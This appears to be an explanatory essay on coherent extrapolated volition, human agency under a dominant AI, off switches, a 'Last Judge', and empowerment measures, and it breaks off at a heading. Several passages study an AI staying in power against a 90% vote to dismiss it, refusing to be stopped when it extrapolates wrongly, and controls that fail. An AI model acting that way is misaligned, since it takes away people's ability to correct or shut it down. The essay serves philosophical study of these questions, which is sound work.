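# Extrapolated human values and the agency of future humans under a dominant AI

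## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers have long disagreed about what goal a very advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should have. Some propose that it act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, instead of on what they ask for today. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put it forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for an AI powerful enough to shape the future of the whole human species.

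Suppose a woman lives under such an AI decades after it came to power. She is healthy, has close friends, and is absorbed in her work restoring old boats. The AI had worked out that she would want this life if she reflected on it at length. It steered her towards the harbour town where she met her teacher, and no person or government could have stopped it. She believes she chose this work. What, if anything, does she still decide?

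People disagree about such cases. A participant in the online discussion *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* gave an extreme version of the example. If sipping from a glass at 10:04:22 were better by a billionth of a percent than sipping three seconds later, the AI would arrange the inputs to the decision so that the person sipped at the better time, and it would do the same for everything else in the world. The commenter took this to be a total loss of human control, "though not necessarily a loss of human agency". *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* offers a reason for separating the two: the physical world already carries out everything a person does, and this doesn't make anyone's decisions unnecessary. On this view, an AI that predicts a person's actions, or performs them on the person's behalf, does not remove the person's influence over them. The comparison works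 well for prediction but less well for the sip of water, because the AI, unlike the laws of physics, steers the person toward a time it prefers.

Others think the loss would be grave even if the AI shared human goals. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI* argued that creating superintelligent agents, even well-intentioned ones, would probably be a kind of existential catastrophe, because a good future requires growing autonomy for individuals and groups.

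### An AI that no one can overrule

In this report, an AI or a unified group of AIs is *dominant* if no human or coalition of humans could stop or overrule it. No such AI exists and nobody knows whether one will, so the evidence about life under one is mostly argument, with some formal models and measurements of present systems.

A dominant AI would be one kind of *singleton*, a category the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton.

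The definition leaves open how much the agency at the top interferes. Bostrom thought a machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. He also thought it possible that a singleton's inhabitants, or their elected representatives, could decide its goals. A dominant AI might also follow people's votes if its own goal required it, but nobody could force it to if its goal were different.

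A singleton that turned bad would be very hard to escape. A badly run state today may lose people to emigration or fall behind its rivals, and its citizens can look abroad for a better model. Bostrom pointed out that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make it permanently stable.

AIs can differ in how they take direction as well as in how much power they have. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his distinction between a *genie* and a *sovereign*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of goals that may be very long-range. An AI running CEV would be a sovereign, because it would have a standing goal and decide for itself how to serve it.

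A genie seems the better choice for human agency because whoever gives the orders keeps an ongoing say in what it does. But for most of humanity, a genie in someone else's hands could be worse than a sovereign whose goal took everyone into account. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, warns that a genie's users face temptation for as long as they use it, whereas with a sovereign it is mainly the builders who do.

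The two are also hard to distinguish. A commenter on the Arbital entry described an AI that consults a human only occasionally and otherwise predicts the human's answer and acts on it. If the predictions are accurate, the results match those of a genie that always asks, but it is much less clear that the human is still deciding.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains what he means by "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a similar example in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would want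 it.

Knowing Fred's volition does not settle how to help him. Yudkowsky lists several options: advise Fred to ask for box B, open the boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Most of these can get Fred the diamond, but they differ greatly in how much they leave for him to decide. Opening the boxes lets him choose well for himself, whereas if somebody moves the diamond, he gets it by asking for box A and wrongly believes that he guessed right. If a helper were ready to move the diamond to whichever box Fred named, his choice would have no effect on whether he got it.

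Fred might care about this himself. Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to include people's wish for freedom along with their other wishes. If he was right, an AI that extrapolated Fred's wishes correctly would also learn how he would like it to help.

In a harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone wants to know what he would have the code of a benevolent AI look like. To answer, he would need years of education, answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps greater intelligence. Different courses of education would lead him to write different code, and the present Fred might not recognise any of these later versions of himself. Even so, some of his present wishes already bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want an AI to fill the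 solar system with paperclips.

A person's *extrapolated volition* is what that person would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky thought that someone helping a friend should stop at the point where the friend would no longer readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thought that an AI needed different precautions, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is his attempt to say what they should be.

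### The definition of coherent extrapolated volition

CEV extends the idea from Fred to humankind. Yudkowsky's definition is one long sentence, which he called poetic and then explained phrase by phrase.

It starts with what we would wish "if we knew more", as in the case of the diamond, where we correct the person's false belief and see what they then ask for. "Thought faster" covers both thinking longer and thinking better. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would disown. Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts others. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve. He believes hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky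 therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" makes the imagined growth social, because the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to what they want.

The AI may act on these extrapolated wishes only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Yudkowsky calls the variation among the outcomes that extrapolation could plausibly reach *spread*. Where humanity's course shows a lot of spread, the AI should keep options open and wait for people to decide, so this condition preserves some role for people's actual decisions. The phrase "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" adds agreement between people, which depends on how strong and clear their preferences are as well as how many people hold them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear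 one held by 10%.

The definition ends by applying the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI first works out which of his desires Fred would want it to include, and then what his volition favours. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite itself or be replaced by something else. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for working out humanity's volition.

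The later statement on Arbital is plainer and more demanding. The AI would do what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. These conditions include nothing equivalent to growing up together. The AI would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips while disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. The entry reserves CEV for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and advises against it for a first attempt.

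### Welfare, representation and agency

A dominant AI could succeed or fail at several things that are easy to confuse. *Welfare* is how well people's lives go. *Representation* means that the AI, or its builders, took a person's volition into account when working out the AI's goal. *Agency* is a person's ability to form their own aims and bring about outcomes by their own decisions.

Yudkowsky mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress at the expense of everything else that people love, including liberty. The people in the story have a kind of welfare but no representation or agency. Anyone who counts liberty as part of a good life will object that they lack welfare too. That reader needs a modified example, in which the programmers consult nobody but, by luck, choose a goal under which people flourish and never miss making the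 decisions that the AI makes for them.

Yudkowsky considered it a real possibility that CEV would give some people representation without the other two. Suppose 80% of extrapolated humanity agrees on one thing and 20% on another, and the majority votes to disenfranchise the minority. The AI counted the minority's volitions like everyone else's, but the minority lost and may now live under rules they detest and cannot change.

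People could have agency under a dominant AI that doesn't follow extrapolated human values. This could happen on a remote island if programmers gave the AI a goal they chose themselves and it had no use for the island. The islanders would make their own laws, choose their crops and quarrel over fishing grounds. Their decisions would take effect, even in a year when they planted too late and went hungry. They would keep this agency for as long as the AI had no use for the island.

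CEV provides representation directly, but it provides agency only through what people turn out to want and the options the AI leaves open. Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to know his personal choices had played a part in the extrapolation, because this would give him a sense of meaning and participation. But he guessed that CEV could work without this, and that a tolerable fit to the statistical aggregate of humankind might be enough.

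*Influence* is broader than agency and comes in several kinds and degrees. A person has influence over an outcome if the outcome depends on their decisions or values. The woman with the boats has influence through her values even if none of her decisions made a difference.

### Who the future humans are

The people whose agency is at stake fall into three groups. Some are alive when the AI adopts its goal and go on living under it, perhaps for a very long time. Others are born later. There may also be minds descended from humans, such as what Bostrom calls an upload, a biological mind transferred to a computer and perhaps enhanced.

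CEV treats these groups differently because its *extrapolation base*, the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, initially contains only humans alive at the time. Someone born a century later enters the calculation only through what earlier people wanted for their descendants, unless the procedure has widened the base. Yudkowsky compared the six billion people alive when he wrote with a future of trillions, quadrillions or octillions of lives, and six billion is only 0.6% of one trillion.

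He defended the choice by arguing that the living "carry the seed complexity" from which everything later would grow. He also thought that at least some of the key decisions were rightfully theirs, since they would be "creating and becoming the minds who rethink" those decisions. The word "becoming" blurs the line between people inside and outside the base. Someone in the base might live for ten thousand years, learning and altering herself along the way. By the end, she may have less in common with her earlier self, whose volition the AI extrapolated, than a child born a year after the extrapolation would have had.

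### Two objections

One objection is that any conditions such an AI could meet are too weak to matter. The AI could count every person's volition and let people choose their own pizza toppings while nothing important ever again depended on what anyone decided.

The other objection is that nobody can specify the conditions, because what a person would want on reflection may depend on how they reflect, and because people mean different things by "influence" and "agency". The AI's builders would then have to pick one definition, and that choice might shape the future more than all the volitions it was supposed to serve.

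## How coherent extrapolated volition is meant to leave humanity in charge

One of the aims Yudkowsky set for CEV was to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". An AI that no one can overrule seems an odd way to do that. His case for it depends on how the AI decides what to do based on people's minds, when it refrains from acting, and who can stop it.

### From separate minds to a common wish

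The AI starts with a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the task needs, and estimates how that person's opinions would change under certain improvements. Yudkowsky described the ideal as reaching into a mind to insert new knowledge, having the person sit and think for a year, or seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty years. The AI only estimates the results, without doing any of this to the living person. Because people influence one another, it also has to estimate how they would have talked and argued along the way.

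Yudkowsky thought a whole population might be much easier to predict than any one of its members. He did not expect the AI to foresee that a particular man would walk into a barbershop in Spokane in five years. But it might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something, without knowing which people. The AI might also have to limit its accuracy, because a simulation detailed enough to predict someone very well might itself be a conscious person.

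The AI uses three quantities to decide how far to rely on its estimates. Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

*Spread* is the variation among plausible results of extrapolation. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about it has spread, but if you will predictably want one, it has none. The uncertainty could come from quantum randomness, information the AI lacks, or a calculation too large to carry out. One open question about what kind of person to become can leave millions of smaller decisions open too. Extrapolation can also reduce spread. Someone who can't choose between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

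*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Your volition is muddled if you would not want a banana once you had one, but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one. Fred's wish for the diamond would be muddled if he refused to consider that it might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, yet was outraged to find box A empty.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to the person they are today. It is measured from their actual decision, called "ground zero". At a short distance, they would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. Fred's volition not to kill Steve is at a medium distance because he would first have to lose his hatred. At a long distance, the present person would find the volition completely incomprehensible.

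Distance greatly affects agency. A helper could offer Fred a short-distance volition as advice and let him act on it himself. Nobody could offer him a long-distance volition this way, so if the AI acted on it, Fred would have to live with a result that no one could justify to him. Yudkowsky could imagine turning the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but he wanted a comprehensible reason for doing so.

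Next, the AI looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement between many people's volitions, with little muddle or spread and no strong opposition. Unlike a simple majority vote, this counts strength of feeling as well as numbers. A wish also gains coherence if it has a more settled philosophy behind it. The drawback is that people with mild or half-formed wishes have less say than people with firm ones. Yudkowsky also wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create.

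Yudkowsky had several reasons for expecting even enemies to agree on some things. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would disown. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Hatreds cancel less well when everybody else dislikes the same small group, because then they add up too.

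The AI must not force agreement where it finds none. Yudkowsky would let it try extrapolating a little further or carrying out the steps in a different order. If that failed, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the required sense. An early version of the AI that found too much spread and muddle would leave the problem pending and either call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

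### Preventing, steering and waiting

How much people's volitions must agree before the AI acts depends on the action. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. It needs the least to rule out one narrow possibility and the most to steer humanity into one narrow future. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

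His example is cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't then push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

An AI that follows this rule leaves people a lot to decide. If it rules out a few disasters, people can still choose among all the other futures, a choice they would lose if it steered them into one particular future. It also should not arrange for someone to sip from a glass at exactly 10:04:22 unless people's volitions agreed very strongly on something that narrow.

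This protection has two gaps. First, many small prohibitions can together act as a command, and the rule doesn't limit their total number. If an AI closes every road out of a village except the one to the harbour, it has chosen where the villagers go, even if each closure needed little agreement. Second, the rule gives the most distant selves their greatest power in the form of a veto. The AI could stop someone from doing something she has wanted to do all her life on the basis of a regret that nobody could explain to her.

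The AI also has to wait where it can't predict humanity's course. For example, if it can't tell whether people would choose, after reflection, to settle other planets or stay on Earth, it should keep both possible. The outcome then depends on what people actually decide, so this is the clearest case of human agency in the procedure.

But this reason to wait depends on the AI's ignorance. If a later version could predict the choice and people's volitions agreed on it, the reason would disappear. Yudkowsky thought that no amount of computing power could make the predictions perfect, because of quantum randomness. In his view, the AI could not perfectly extrapolate humanity in advance even if people were uploads running on hardware sealed off from the outside world. If he is right, some uncertainty will always remain, but it may not fall on the decisions that people most want to make.

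He also expected restraint because he guessed that people would want the AI to look for solutions that were good enough across the range of plausible volitions, rather than the single best solution. Such an AI would give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave people to do humanity's work and decide their own future.

### The switch to direct voting

Yudkowsky believed that CEV would shift to direct voting once people were mature enough, without the AI needing a special rule for it. In his view, direct voting is a bad idea only because people's decisions don't match their volitions. Fred, for example, wants the diamond but asks for box A, which doesn't contain it. A person's passing whim counts for something in the extrapolation, but it may be overridden if their future self would be horrified by it. As people become wiser and better informed, their decisions move closer to their volitions,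 until their votes can settle what humanity's volition is.

The AI decides whether people have reached that point, because only the AI can compare how they would vote with what it thinks they would want on reflection. People don't know the latter, and Yudkowsky preferred that they not find out. He guessed that CEV would harm people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, since they might start asking their volitions for answers and stop inventing their own philosophies. "I need to make my own decisions," he wrote, "so that someday I can grow up and vote." The AI's silence would help people form their own aims, but it would also make it very hard for them to contest a finding that they weren't ready.

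Under CEV, people would get the vote when their decisions already agreed with their volitions as the AI estimated them, so the vote would change very little on the first day. It would matter more if people later voted for something that went against the AI's estimate, and got it. By contrast, a democracy that gives people the vote at eighteen doesn't check beforehand that they will vote as their wiser selves would, and it doesn't take the vote away when they choose badly.

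It isn't clear that people would be in charge. Yudkowsky wrote that their direct vote "could determine their volition", which suggests that they would rule even when they made mistakes. But he also stressed that the AI would make the switch to voting by following the same procedure as before, not as a special case. In that case, the AI should give votes less weight again as soon as they moved away from its estimate of people's volition, and people would keep their power only if they used it well. Even then, they could settle questions that their volitions left open.

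The AI might also never find people ready. Yudkowsky set no deadline, and the gap might not close. As people grow wiser, the views they would reach with still more thought may advance too. Children would keep being born with everything to learn. An AI that prevents the worst mistakes also removes some of the experience that helps people learn to choose, which is why one way to help Fred was to let him open the wrong box.

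If the gap stayed open, people could still decide matters on which their volitions diverged, and these might include important ones. Those in the extrapolation base would still be represented. But they could not end the arrangement just by deciding to. Suppose 90% of living people voted to dismiss the AI, but it estimated that nearly all of them would, on reflection, be glad it had stayed. The AI would take the vote into account, but it could still stay.

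### The escape hatch and the off switch

Yudkowsky included what he called an escape hatch. If extrapolation shows that people would not want an AI to carry out their extrapolated volitions, the AI replaces itself with something they would prefer or shuts down in an orderly way. For example, the AI might learn to predict people successfully, find that they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to do so, and stop. The escape hatch needs no separate rule because it follows from doing what people would want. Yudkowsky contrasted it with plans to give an AI a fixed list of moral principles, which leave humanity stuck if the programmers chose the wrong ones.

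That is an advantage, but the voters who wanted to dismiss the AI could not stop it themselves. The AI stops when it concludes that they would want it to on reflection. This safeguard also gives little protection if the AI extrapolates badly, because the AI would make the same errors when it worked out whether people wanted it to stop.

A *Last Judge* could catch some of these errors from outside. The judge is a person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI starts irrevocably and can only tell it to go ahead or stop. Yudkowsky wasn't sure a judge would be necessary. He thought it depended on what checks a finished theory of safe AI would require, and he wanted proof that the AI could do these checks better than its programmers before anyone relied on it.

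Limiting the judge to a single bit keeps them from imposing a future of their own. Yudkowsky applied the same principle to the programmers: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers may refuse to take part, vote to dissolve the AI, or leave the decision to a Last Judge, but they may not adjust a running CEV until it gives the answer they like. He regarded that as taking over the world.

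Programmers who use an off switch to reject one procedure after another until they like the result have in effect chosen the result. Picking one option out of *n* gives them log₂ *n* bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, or 1.6 bits. Sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits, and he thought that anyone who needed that many should rethink the strategy.

All of these checks take place before the AI is irrevocably started. Yudkowsky thought the programmers must at some point stop having any special role, and from then on no human can turn the AI off. People living under the AI a century later would depend on a single yes-or-no decision by a judge they never met, who might have rejected a good future because it was strange.

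It is hard to decide whether to check the outcome, because checking brings the temptation to change it. Arbital illustrates this with ancient Greeks who build a CEV. If they look at the outcome, the lack of glorious deaths in battle may horrify them so much that they override it. If they virtuously refuse to look, a hidden fault may turn their world into paperclips. As a compromise, the entry suggests that a lone volunteer check the outcome in a room full of explosives, which go off if the volunteer answers 0, so that nobody else learns anything beyond the answer.

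The same entry suggests another check, in case most people's volitions turn out to be appallingly selfish. The AI works out a separate CEV for the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and this CEV votes yes or no on everyone's CEV. If the vote is no, the AI extrapolates humanity again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV then votes again, and a second no shuts the AI down. This is further from a plain off switch than anything in the 2004 paper, because rejecting the first result leads to a second one, changed in a direction the builders chose. The contributors' extrapolated selves cast the votes in this check, so even the builders' actual decisions no longer count.

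A check that relies on extrapolation can fail in the same way as the thing it is checking. The LessWrong post *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* considers a judge who is himself the product of extrapolation. The builders try to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is. The resulting mind is based on the details of Steve's neurons but differs from him in important ways. It understands exactly what has happened and knows that it did not come from a human, so it feels uncomfortable about vetoing anything that humans have started and approves a terrible goal. Steve doesn't see the problem, and the AI has no reason to regard it as one.

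The story is far-fetched, though the post also gives more ordinary cases. A team might launch a dangerous AI only because it trusted the switch. Or a team racing a rival might see the switch trigger repeatedly, conclude that it was faulty and disable it. Yudkowsky's original judge is a living person, so Steve's problem wouldn't arise, but a living person may not understand the future they are looking at.

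### What changed within two days

Yudkowsky revised the paper within two days of writing it and left the revision in the final text. He had come to think he was confusing CEV as an initial dynamic with CEV as what he called a "Nice Place to Live". The initial dynamic is a process that works out what humanity wants and is replaced if people prefer something else. A "Nice Place to Live" is a world in which people might stay, and it could have extra features, such as a few simple background rules that everyone can understand. He thought the initial dynamic should leave these features out because they were guesses, added complexity, and might be hard to remove later.

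The rules on coherence and on influence (the paper's term for what the AI does based on people's agreement) now fell into this optional category. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they didn't get in the way of replacing it with something better.

Yudkowsky's reason was that a requirement to compromise is very hard to remove. If every large change needs broad agreement, so does changing that requirement, and humanity may be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He therefore wanted to let a "sufficiently strong win" rewrite the whole procedure. He would require compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules.

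The original rules gave people some protection whatever humanity turned out to want, and this revision removes much of it. Under those rules, the AI would prevent things more readily than it steered, and it would need very wide agreement before steering people into a narrow future. That protection was never permanent, because CEV could always replace itself. But replacing the whole procedure may be the AI's largest act of steering, so the original rules could have required more agreement for it than for almost anything else. After the revision, Yudkowsky specifically wanted to avoid requiring "unrealistic unanimity" for it.

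The extrapolated majority that voted to disenfranchise a minority could therefore make its victory permanent more easily. It could also choose a successor that never switched to direct voting. The rule about leaving options open is part of the definition of CEV, so it probably survives in the initial dynamic, but the successor could drop it.

The change could also help human agency. If people would want firm guarantees, the AI could adopt them without having to win over every objector. Yudkowsky guessed that the successor would contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound all later systems even if people changed their minds. He refused to write one himself, and expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Under the revision, human agency depends on whether people would choose to keep deciding things for themselves. Yudkowsky thought they probably would, but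 he offered this as a guess, and there was no way to test it.

Yudkowsky continued to develop CEV after the revision, in an Arbital entry last edited in 2023. An old wiki summary reports that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately, but he was referring to the essay.

### An external god

Yudkowsky considered it a philosophical advantage of CEV that "at no point does humanity turn its destiny over to an external god". He was partly right, because the AI's aims come from human minds, and it would act differently if people had different values. It also has no moral authority. Yudkowsky wrote that if CEV did something he disagreed with, he would have no obligation to change his mind.

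But the AI decides what people's values imply, and it acts on the answer whether or not they agree. Before direct voting begins, people's values influence the largest decisions, but people have little agency over those decisions. The woman who restores boats might have helped shape the AI's goal through her love of the sea, without having to decide anything. Members of a parliament who pass a law, by contrast, could have voted against it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that responsibility for a particular choice under CEV would be hard to trace, because perhaps no human had intended it.

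Samantha Atkins raised a similar objection with him, and he published it with the paper. She argued that whatever he called the AI, it would be a solution from outside humanity, an alien "gift" to fix what humanity could not. She asked why humanity shouldn't instead improve itself until it could take care of its own problems.

Yudkowsky replied that CEV was the best solution he could imagine for the time being. He said it would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up" and need not last forever. To the objection that the solution came from outside, he answered that his institute's programmers and donors were human and had intended many problems to be fixed. He therefore counted this as humanity solving its own problems, "if on a highly abstract level".

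The reply shows that some humans would be responsible for the rescue. For everyone else, Atkins's objection stands, because they did not build the AI, pay for it or agree to it. A better answer is that the AI is temporary, but this works only if it does hand over power, and the AI itself would judge when people were ready. The paper gives little direct reply to her question about self-improvement. Arbital later mentioned the danger that people left to themselves for a thousand years might accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains. That is a reason to give people some protection while they change, but it doesn't show that the protector should also carry out their extrapolated wishes.

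### A goal for the second AI

On Arbital, Yudkowsky advised against CEV for a first attempt, partly because of the wording of its definition. An AI can't extrapolate a human or work out what it means to "know more" without already understanding a great deal about what people mean. The builders might need one system that learns goals, a second on top of it that interprets their instructions as they meant them, and CEV on top of both.

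Yudkowsky's 2022 *AGI Ruin*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrasts two ways to make a powerful AI safe. One is to build a *corrigible* AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but lets them correct it or shut it down. The other is to build a sovereign that runs something like CEV. It would want exactly what people would want on reflection, so it would be safe to run even if it didn't let anyone stop it. He thought neither would work on the first try, and that CEV was the more hopeless of the two because what the AI would have to learn was too complicated to teach.

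The escape hatch and the switch to direct voting work only if the AI has learned to extrapolate people correctly. If it has learned something slightly different, it will consult that instead and still refuse to let anyone stop it.

Arbital's alternative is to first build a more limited AI that carries out particular tasks, and to use it to remove the immediate danger. Everyone on the project could agree in advance to make CEV the goal of their second AI. Human decisions would play a larger part, at least for a time, because living people would choose what the first AI did and whether to build the second. But those people would be the few who controlled the first AI, and they might not want to give up control. Arbital proposes setting up commitments, checks and balances early, so that whoever is in charge later still works towards CEV.

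## How much influence would count, and how it can be measured

Whether people under a dominant AI would still have influence depends on how much difference their decisions must make to count as influence. Suppose the AI is about to build a slipway in the harbour town where the woman restores her boats. On the morning before construction starts, she goes for a walk on the beach.

### Four conditions

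Her walk leaves footprints, scares off some gulls and adds an entry to the AI's record of who was on the beach. This meets the weakest condition, that a person's acts leave some causal *trace* in the world.

Suppose next that the AI thinks two sites for the slipway are equally good, and chooses between them by whether the number of footprints is odd or even. The site now depends on where she chose to walk. This is *dependence*, meaning that the outcome could have been different had she chosen differently. But she doesn't know about the rule, so she has no more control over the slipway than if the AI had tossed a coin.

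If the AI instead promises to build wherever she plants a flag, she has *selection*, because she can foresee the result of each choice and pick the one she prefers. The strongest condition adds *importance*, which means the outcomes a person can select must matter to them. If she mainly wants to leave the town and the AI won't let her, the flag gives her control over something she cares little about.

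Almost any world with people in it meets the condition of trace. A prisoner in solitary confinement wears down the floor, and someone has to bring him food. The people in *With Folded Hands* leave traces because the robots have to notice what people are doing in order to stop them. An AI that controls people closely has to keep track of them, so tighter control may increase the traces they leave.

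Requiring large traces wouldn't help. Tiny disturbances can grow in chaotic systems such as the weather, so a person's walk might change the date of a storm years later, but that wouldn't mean she controls storms. If "people will still influence the future" means only that their acts leave traces, then it would be true under nearly every dominant AI, including one that decided everything for them. This is the core of the objection that the conditions are too weak to matter.

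Requiring the outcome to depend on what people do rules out more cases. Suppose a guardian AI makes sure that the slipway goes to the best site whatever anyone does. The footprints are still there, but the site no longer depends on them. Similarly, when the helper moves the diamond to whichever box Fred names, that box will contain the diamond whatever he chooses. But the rule about odd and even footprints shows that an outcome can depend on what people do even when they are quite helpless.

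Under CEV, people would also have influence through their values, and this influence fares differently on the four conditions. There is some dependence, because the AI's goal might have been very slightly different if the woman had loved mountains instead of the sea, although one person's values would rarely change a result based on billions of people. There is no selection, because she didn't come to love the sea in order to shape the AI's goal and couldn't have foreseen the effect. But CEV does well on importance, since it starts from what matters to people. The flag on the beach, by contrast, gives her selection without importance.

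### Counting choices in bits

*Empowerment* is a measure, in bits, of how reliably an agent's actions can select among outcomes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of "how much control or influence" an agent has, in a phrase that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes. In its simplest form it is

*E* = max I(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is the action, *S* is the state that results, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, meaning all ways of assigning a probability to each one. The mutual information I(*A*; *S*) is the amount by which learning the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the state. In symbols it is H(*S*) − H(*S*|*A*), where H is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a draw from four equally likely results has 2.

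The formula takes a maximum because it is meant to measure what someone could do. A person who has always gone to the same café could still go elsewhere. The introductory survey *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure depends only on how an agent could affect the world, whether or not it ever does.

Suppose the woman boards a ferry with four buttons, each of which takes her to a different island. If she presses them equally often, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will land, and none after seeing which button she pressed. No other way of choosing removes more uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. In general, perfect control over *N* distinguishable states gives log₂ *N* bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes. If each button works only nine times in ten and otherwise takes her to one of the other three islands at random, her empowerment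 falls to 1.37 bits.

Now a guardian AI works out which island is best for her and takes her there whichever button she presses. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) states that an agent has no empowerment when every action leads to the same next state, so hers is 0. It is 0 even if the AI is right and she would have chosen that island anyway.

The score is also 0 if each press spins a wheel that picks the island at random. The result may change from press to press, but knowing which button she pressed doesn't help the observer predict where she will land. Living with the guardian might be very different from living with the wheel, but both score 0 because neither lets her choose the island.

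Empowerment measures only part of selection, because it leaves out whether people know what their actions do. Four working buttons would score 2 bits with or without labels. The secret rule about footprints gives the woman 1 bit of empowerment over the slipway, although she has never heard of the rule.

This measure ignores how much a choice matters, so an AI could give everyone a high score by offering them only trivial choices. If the four buttons changed the colour of her bedroom wall instead of steering the ferry, she would still have 2 bits, the same as if she were choosing among four careers or four constitutions for the town.

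The result also depends on what counts as part of the state. The guardian's ferry scores 0 only if the state is the island where she lands. If it includes the AI's record of which button she pressed, the four buttons lead to four distinguishable states and the score goes back up to 2 bits, so a mere record of her choice counts as control. Researchers can avoid this by choosing what *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls a sensor, which picks out the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. But somebody has to choose those parts before measuring anything.

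### A board of useless switches

An AI that tried to maximise people's empowerment could leave them unable to do anything they wanted. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this with an example. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot chooses which of two control panels will work.

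One panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person could want. At each step she can flip one or do nothing, so she has eight options. Over three steps there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, so her empowerment is 9 bits. The other panel lets her reach any one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which makes only 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment picks the switches, and she never reaches her goal. More switches or more steps would widen the gap in empowerment without limit.

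The same paper considers a measure that does take goals into account. *Goal revelation* is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happened. In an example with two goals, a panel that delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise delivers neither scores 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the panel so that pursuing each goal produces the other, the person never gets what she wants, but the panel still scores 0.9 bits because the observer can infer her goal from getting the other one.

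These examples are artificial, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states. Every outcome was somebody's possible goal and nothing was rewired, which ruled out both kinds of failure. The best state by empowerment was also the best by goal revelation in only 57.8% of the environments. The two measures were clearly correlated, but an AI that maximised one would often have chosen differently from an AI that maximised the other.

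### When an AI gives people what they want

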